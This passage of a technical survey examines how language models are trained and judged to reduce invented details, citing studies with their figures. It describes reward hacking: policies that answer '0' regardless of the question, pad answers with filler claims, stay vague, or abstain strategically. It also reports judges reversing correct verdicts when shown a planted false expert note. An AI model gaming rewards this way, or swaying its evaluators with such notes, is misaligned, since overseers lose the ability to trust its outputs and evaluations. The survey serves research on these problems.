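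Kim and colleagues then tried seven existing methods that use a model's uncertainty to find errors. The methods corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones. They failed to flag about a third of each kind. The miss rates may be similar partly because a persistent error in this study need not be the same wrong answer every time. If a model names a different wrong year in each version, the error counts as persistent, but comparing the answers would reveal it. Tan's team studied the harder case, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer.

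Models often differ in which errors they repeat. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A second model can therefore catch many of these errors, but it is limited by shared mistakes, as panels of judges are.

### True details that seldom recur

Scoring by agreement also penalises true details that the policy rarely mentions. Suppose a biography correctly names a person's first employer, but only 3 of 20 other biographies mention it. SelfCheckGPT prompts a model to judge whether each passage supports the sentence, so a passage that omits the employer counts against the sentence as much as one that contradicts it. The true sentence scores 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the most suspect. A sentence with an invented year that appears in 12 of the 20 scores only 0.40.

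The question-by-question method of Farquhar and colleagues handles this case better because it uses a direct question about the employer. It takes more computation because every claim needs its own questions and set of answers.

Consensus scoring can also reject a cautious answer. Suppose nine of ten samples invent a menu path and one gives Answer B's honest statement about the documentation. No other sample supports that statement. If the invented paths mostly differ, a filter that declines when there is no majority will still protect the user, but a system that returns the most common answer will choose a path that two samples happened to share.

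### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also train a policy on the agreement among its own answers. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This needs no answer key, but if 60% of the answers give the same invented year, training rewards the policy for giving that year.

A wrong majority then reinforces itself, as it does with judges trained on their own majority verdicts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the reward is least reliable on the questions where the policy most needs correcting. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

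Rewarding a model when its answers agree can increase agreement without a matching gain in accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5 7B trained on competition mathematics, where agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under rewards based on the correct answers. A model can also collapse to giving a single answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5 3B learned to answer "0" to science questions regardless of their content. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

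An answer of "0" contains little or no invented detail, but it shows how a policy can satisfy a reward for agreement without knowing anything. In ordinary prose, a policy could do the same by making vague statements that fit any question, or by always inventing the same detail. Repeating the same invention would completely defeat the coincidence test, which depends on inventions that vary.

Majority voting sometimes works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why. It examines whether the errors in the votes have a shared component across whole batches of questions. Unrelated wrong votes may largely cancel out when the program averages their effects on the model. A habit of placing settings under "Advanced" would be harder to cancel, because it pushes the model in the same direction on many questions. According to the paper, the conditions under which training on majority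 votes succeeds are still unsettled.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a system that detects during training when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority forms. Timing matters because the reward strengthens whatever the policy already prefers, according to *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), which models the process as a race between the leading answers.

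### Rewarding statements that recur

Long answers have no single result to vote on, so in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) rewarded statements that recurred across answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question, treated each sentence as one statement, and grouped similar sentences. An answer gained a point for each sentence in a group of at least two and lost a point for each remaining sentence. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

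A group of two is a lenient standard. An invented year drawn evenly from 20 options would reappear in at least one of the other 29 answers

1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 77%

of the time. An invented exact day from the same period would reappear only 0.4% of the time. However, the program grouped sentences by overall similarity, so it might also have put two sentences together that differed only in their dates.

This study comes closest to measuring invented detail before and after training on agreement. It reports the average number of claims per answer and the share that Wikipedia supports. Multiplying the two gives a rough count of supported claims per answer.

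| Model and test | Supported claims, before → after | Unsupported claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general topics | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3 Mini, general topics | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

The supported share rose in all four rows, but for different reasons. Llama wrote more supported claims and slightly more unsupported ones. Phi-3 cut its unsupported claims by more than a third, though it also lost some true ones. Chen and colleagues explain that fewer of Phi-3's statements recurred across its answers, so the scoring favoured shorter answers, which contained fewer statements that could lose points.

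A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. The counts also cover every kind of claim, including vague ones, and none of the training studies described here counts invented dates, settings or sources separately.

### Agreement between reasoning steps

*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent. It recommends rewarding correctness as well as consistency, to rule out trivial solutions such as always answering "0". Hu, Hu and colleagues published a method of this kind for models that reason in steps in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (July 2026).

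The model attempts each problem eight times. It then compares every step of an attempt with the other attempts, and records +1 if another attempt supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. Attempts that reached the correct final answer have a weight of 0.8 and the rest a weight of 0.2. If two wrong attempts support a step and one right attempt contradicts it, the step scores

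0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4,

although most of the votes were in its favour. The training program starts from the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, and adjusts it by up to 20% for each step according to these scores.

On Qwen3 4B Instruct, the average score over seven benchmarks was 66.0%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary GRPO. Scores on factual tests rose only slightly, from 54.5% to 55.3% on TruthfulQA and from 17.8% to 19.5% on HotpotQA. Training took about 40% longer.

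Hu and colleagues sorted the model's errors by cause. In one type, the model gets a fact wrong during its reasoning but right when asked about it separately. These errors fell from 22.8% of all answers to 16.9%. Errors on facts that the model also got wrong when asked separately barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.2%. The baseline was the model before any of this training, so ordinary GRPO may account for some of the larger drop. But one would expect this pattern from a reward for agreement, which can help a model use facts it already has. An invented menu path for an unfamiliar program belongs to the type that barely changed.

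### Agreement with what the base model knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for stating facts that the base model, the starting point for training, reliably gets right, rather than for matching its own other answers.

The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and used the rest as a checklist for that question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true. They did all the checking before training the policy, so that training needed no searches.

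One part of the reward measures how many checklist items an answer includes and whether it gets them right. The other is the reward model's average score for the answer's claims. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B with each part alone and with both, and tested each version on long questions based on Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the amount of supported information in the answer.

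| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the answers far more accurate but cut recall by almost half. The policy could raise its average by leaving out any claim that looked doubtful, including true ones. The checklist countered this by rewarding true information. With both rewards, the policy had higher accuracy and recall than the base model.

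The checklist also keeps rare details, since a claim that appears in only one of the eight samples can still be included if Wikipedia supports it. A false claim is left out even if it appears in all eight. Repeated sampling is used only to collect claims the model can make, and those claims are then selected based on the evidence.

Wikipedia has little information on menu paths in obscure programs. When the verifier found too little evidence to support or refute a claim, Li and colleagues' method left the claim out of both the checklist and the reward model's training data. The reward model would therefore have to score an invented path by its resemblance to claims about other subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't teach a model new facts, and suggest adding retrieval or human-annotated data for tasks that require new facts.

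## Checking details against evidence, and the cost of rewarding caution

Consensus scoring compares verdicts or answers with one another, not with outside evidence. To check an answer against evidence, developers usually split it into individual statements, search for a source for each one, and have a language model decide whether the source supports it. If an answer makes T statements and sources support S of them, its precision is S/T. Developers can use precision as a reward, so that unsupported details lower the score.

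Answer A makes four such statements, and checking them takes different sources. A search of the vendor's help site would find no page called "Managing sync". Release notes could show that version 4.2 came out on another date, or that it added no such option. The manual can't confirm or rule out the menu path, so a person or an agent would have to open the program. None of the four has a source, so A's precision is 0.

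### When the search finds nothing

A statement may be true even if the search finds no source for it. If a developer counts such statements as errors, the policy also loses credit for true details that the search missed. If the developer leaves them out of the score, the policy can invent details about obscure products without penalty. The judge could instead use what it learned in training, but it would then have the same weakness as a reference-free judge.

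*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of training models to be more factual. Its checker compares each claim with ten web search results and counts unsupported claims as false. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were, so about a third of the rejected claims deserved credit. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers.

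Answer B could also do badly with such a checker. It correctly states that the documentation gives no location for the setting, but no passage confirms this. Its suggestion to try the account or sync area is a sensible guess with no source. To give B credit, the checker would have to read the whole manual and accept the absence of the setting as evidence. PCFJudge's small bonus for calibrated uncertainty rewards this kind of answer, but the bonus relies on the judge's impression of the text.

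### Why strict checking shortens answers

*From Refuse to Richness* trained models with a strict version of the reward. An answer earned 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. Language models also wrote a checklist of points that a useful answer to each question should cover. The paper tested the checklist as a reward by itself, and a combined reward that gave 50% weight to strict grounding, 40% to the checklist and 10% to beating the original model's answer in a comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B.

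| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Strict grounding | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Strict grounding nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the user needed. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, and coverage fell by more than half. In early runs, that model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because a shorter answer has fewer sentences that can be unsupported. The researchers then added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

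The strict reward seems to have taught Qwen to use a source rather than to recognise what it didn't know. The share of its biographies with no unsupported sentences rose from about 15% to 50% when it had a reference text, but fell from about 10% to under 1% when it wrote from memory. Half of the training questions had no document, so the judge had to check those answers against its own knowledge. The paper has no count of invented dates, names or sources separate from other unsupported content.

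### Three answers to one question

Suppose the manual does cover the sync setting, and a useful answer should make three points: where the switch is, that it affects only one device, and how to sync by hand afterwards. A policy writes three answers:

- The **invented** answer makes five statements. The manual supports only one, that the program syncs automatically.
- The **vague** answer states only that the program syncs automatically.
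- The **supported** answer makes five statements and covers all three points, but gets the version number wrong.

The last column of the table gives the harmonic mean of precision P and coverage C, 2PC/(P + C), which is low whenever either is low.

| Answer | Supported statements | Points covered | Strict grounding | Precision only | Precision and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
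| Vague | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Supported | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The vague answer scores highest under both rewards that ignore coverage. Strict grounding also gives the supported answer the same score as the invented one because the supported answer contains one error, so a policy that sometimes makes mistakes would learn to say as little as possible. With coverage added to the reward, the supported answer scores highest.

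How a developer adds coverage to the score also matters. *From Refuse to Richness* tested an equal mix of strict grounding and a checklist score that reaches 0.8 when an answer covers every required point. This mix would give the vague answer 0.5 and the supported answer, with its one slip, 0.4. The slip would therefore still lower the score more than leaving out all the useful content. Without it, the supported answer would score 0.9.

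Scoring coverage can bring back the original problem if the checklist includes something the evidence doesn't contain. In the earlier example, the manual gives no location for the setting. A checklist based on the question alone would still require one, so Answer A might get credit for its invented path while Answer B could not get any. The checklist should instead list what the evidence can support, including a statement that the manual doesn't cover the setting. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the models used a reference text to write the checklist when the question came with one.

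### Rewarding only what is necessary and correct

Most rubrics reward added content, so training on them tends to produce long answers with more errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a precision score that counts a sentence only if it is both necessary and correct, then takes the harmonic mean of that score and rubric coverage.

A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. If a policy names five possible menus in five sentences, each sentence gets only a fifth of the credit for the location. Guessing widely therefore brings less reward than it does under an ordinary rubric.

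Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Length in characters | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
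| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria asked for answers with no padding and "nothing fabricated". Adding them to the rubric made little difference, probably because each is scored pass or fail for the whole answer and the other criteria still reward additions. Scoring every sentence had a large effect. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead of the harmonic mean, coverage fell to 26.2%, because the policy could offset missing content with higher precision.

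This reward may reduce invented detail less than the table suggests. The precision score doesn't separate incorrect sentences from unnecessary ones, and the researchers didn't count invented details separately. Training with this reward led to much better ratings for factual correctness than training with rubric rewards, but the ratings were only similar to the original model's. During training, a language model judged correctness without looking for sources.

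### Credit that depends on support

Judges sometimes credit an answer for content it doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave the edited answers 82.0% of the credit it had given the intact ones, and GPT-5.4 mini gave 69.8%.

MetaRubric makes the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the allowed evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three:

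credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

If the judge gives the invented menu path 0.9 for satisfaction, 1 for coverage and 0 for support, the path gets no reward. The rubric reward for the whole answer also can't exceed a score for how well the evidence supports all its claims. This limit would catch the invented "Managing sync" page even if no criterion mentioned support pages.

On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts, MetaRubric improved accuracy over ordinary rubric training by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, which could be chance because Fan and Yoon trained each model once. Fan and Yoon also rewrote the criteria and adjusted the criteria's weights during training. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores on two other medical benchmarks by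 1.2 and 2.6 points. None of these figures measures invented detail separately, and a model can answer a PubMedQA question correctly while inventing a statistic in its explanation.

### Rules, code and changing penalties

Giving the judge better instructions takes much less compute. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write evaluation guides from 100 example cases per subject. The guide to factual questions for Qwen3 8B includes the rule "Treat implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations". On the Factuality section of RewardBench 2, the benchmark used to test PCFJudge, guides raised accuracy from 52.2% to 64.3% for Qwen3 8B and from 69.1% to 84.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Once written, a guide lengthens the prompt but requires no extra calls.

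Yue and colleagues did not test the rule about specifics by itself. A simpler guide had already raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 80.7%, so much of the gain came from giving the judge any guide at all. The judge also has no sources, so it can reject only details that seem implausible. It would catch an absurd feature but not a sync option under "Advanced", and it could penalise surprising but true details. The guides generally improved best-of-N selection, but the researchers did not use them in reinforcement learning.

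Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, gave a rubric judge a Python interpreter, which lets it count words, check formats and do arithmetic exactly. The judge could verify that an answer has three steps and fewer than 100 words, but it would need a search tool or access to the program to verify that the menu exists. The study doesn't report results on invented detail.

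Other developers update the reward as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 32 recent answers every five training steps, look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and add up to one new penalty. A judge then checked every answer, and each penalty that applied lowered the reward by 0.5. Near the end of training, the policy scored higher than one trained with the reward model alone, with 3.84 against 3.39 on a counselling benchmark and 60.8 against 56.0 on a creative writing benchmark.

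This method can find habits that nobody anticipated. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". But Baldo and colleagues did not measure invented detail or check any sources. A penalty for citing support pages would apply equally to real and invented pages.

### How policies exploit factuality rewards

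A policy can raise its precision by adding true statements that don't help the user. Amatya and colleagues call these *filler claims*. One of the methods they compared, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main term is

S / (1 + T),

where S again counts supported claims and T all claims. An answer with four supported claims out of five gets 4/6, or 0.67. Five true but irrelevant claims would raise this to 9/11, or 0.82, although the wrong detail would still be there. The full method also rewards relevance, but this had little effect on the total.

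Filler appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from the models that wrote long answers. Removing claims that a language model labeled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. In the manual check, only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant, so the true drop was probably smaller.

Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. They show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training on that reward produced more filler. 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the lowest rate in the range. They trained it for only a tenth of the original method's steps, so longer training might have had a larger effect.

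A policy can also keep its precision high by saying almost nothing. A model trained with FAITH made an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the untrained model, and had the highest precision of all. Its output closely resembles the vague answer in the example. When Amatya and colleagues used all five methods to train the same Llama model, none made it substantially more factual than the untrained version. They used small models and trained each one once.

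Rewarding a model for declining can also make it decline too often. A method called KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with other rewards. Under these three rewards, answering scores higher than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, which works like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. A policy that is right 60% of the time and can't tell which answers it knows would therefore score higher by declining every question. In the reproduction, runs that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of training on examples collapsed into refusals. A run that used a different learning rate and included the initial stage ended with a refusal rate of 0.2%, so the reward does not make collapse inevitable.

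*Strategic abstention* means avoiding an answer because doing so earns more reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use the term for the behavior of a model trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Answering earned no reward, and leaving out the answer left more room for text that did.

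However, the model may not have learned to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward encouraged longer ones and the answer had to come last, so the limit may have cut it off, as Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge. Their reward also didn't check evidence, so the result can't show that grounding rewards cause abstention. It does show that a format check is a weak substitute for evidence. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses passed, but the check doesn't establish whether the cases exist.

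### Judges that find the evidence and ignore it

Giving a judge access to evidence doesn't guarantee that its verdict will follow from that evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. After recording each judge's usual verdict, the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

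In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the agent because, according to the note, some requirements were unmet. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note, so it didn't need more evidence. The two open-weight judges more often invented support for the note or stopped investigating too early.

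A policy usually can't add a note to the judge's instructions, but it can claim in its own answer that an expert has checked the details. The closest test to this put the note in the middle of the agent's record, where it had about half the effect. Brown and colleagues tested completed tasks rather than answers with invented detail, so we can't use the 40% to predict how often a judge would accept a menu path after finding no trace of it. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake. Retraining judges on biased examples risks a similar overcorrection.

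### More roles or more votes

Developers can also divide the checking between several models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 claims with fixed evidence, so that no method could gain by finding better sources. In its "Tribunal", two models propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the source. Another model then judges what each quotation establishes, without being shown which side proposed it. The program derives a verdict from the accepted quotations, or abstains.

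| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge (9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger judge (27 billion) | 156 |
| Five votes by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Smaller judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it decides | 195 |
| Tribunal alone | 153–164 |

The extra roles helped no more than voting, at a similar cost. By itself, the Tribunal did worse than the single small judge because it abstained on almost half of the claims. The larger judge also abstained far more often than the smaller one, and was no more accurate when it did decide. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the judges and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from memory, but a developer who wants every verdict to rest on the evidence would have to reject those too.

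The judge read the passages in a different order for each of its five votes, which is a form of permutation consensus. Consensus can therefore also help a judge read evidence more reliably.

### What checking costs

PCFJudge scores four answers with seven calls and works for any question. Searching for evidence can take far more steps. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model's biographies contained about 28 claims each, so checking four of them claim by claim would take about 110 searches, plus the calls that extract and judge the claims.

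Checking takes much less work when the developer already has the right document. The judge in *From Refuse to Richness* labels every sentence and checklist point in one call per answer. Each training step still took 512 calls, because it used 64 questions with eight answers each.

A developer could also search only for details that a user would act on or that are easy to invent. Answer A has four such details, and one search of the vendor's help site would be enough to cast doubt on the support page.
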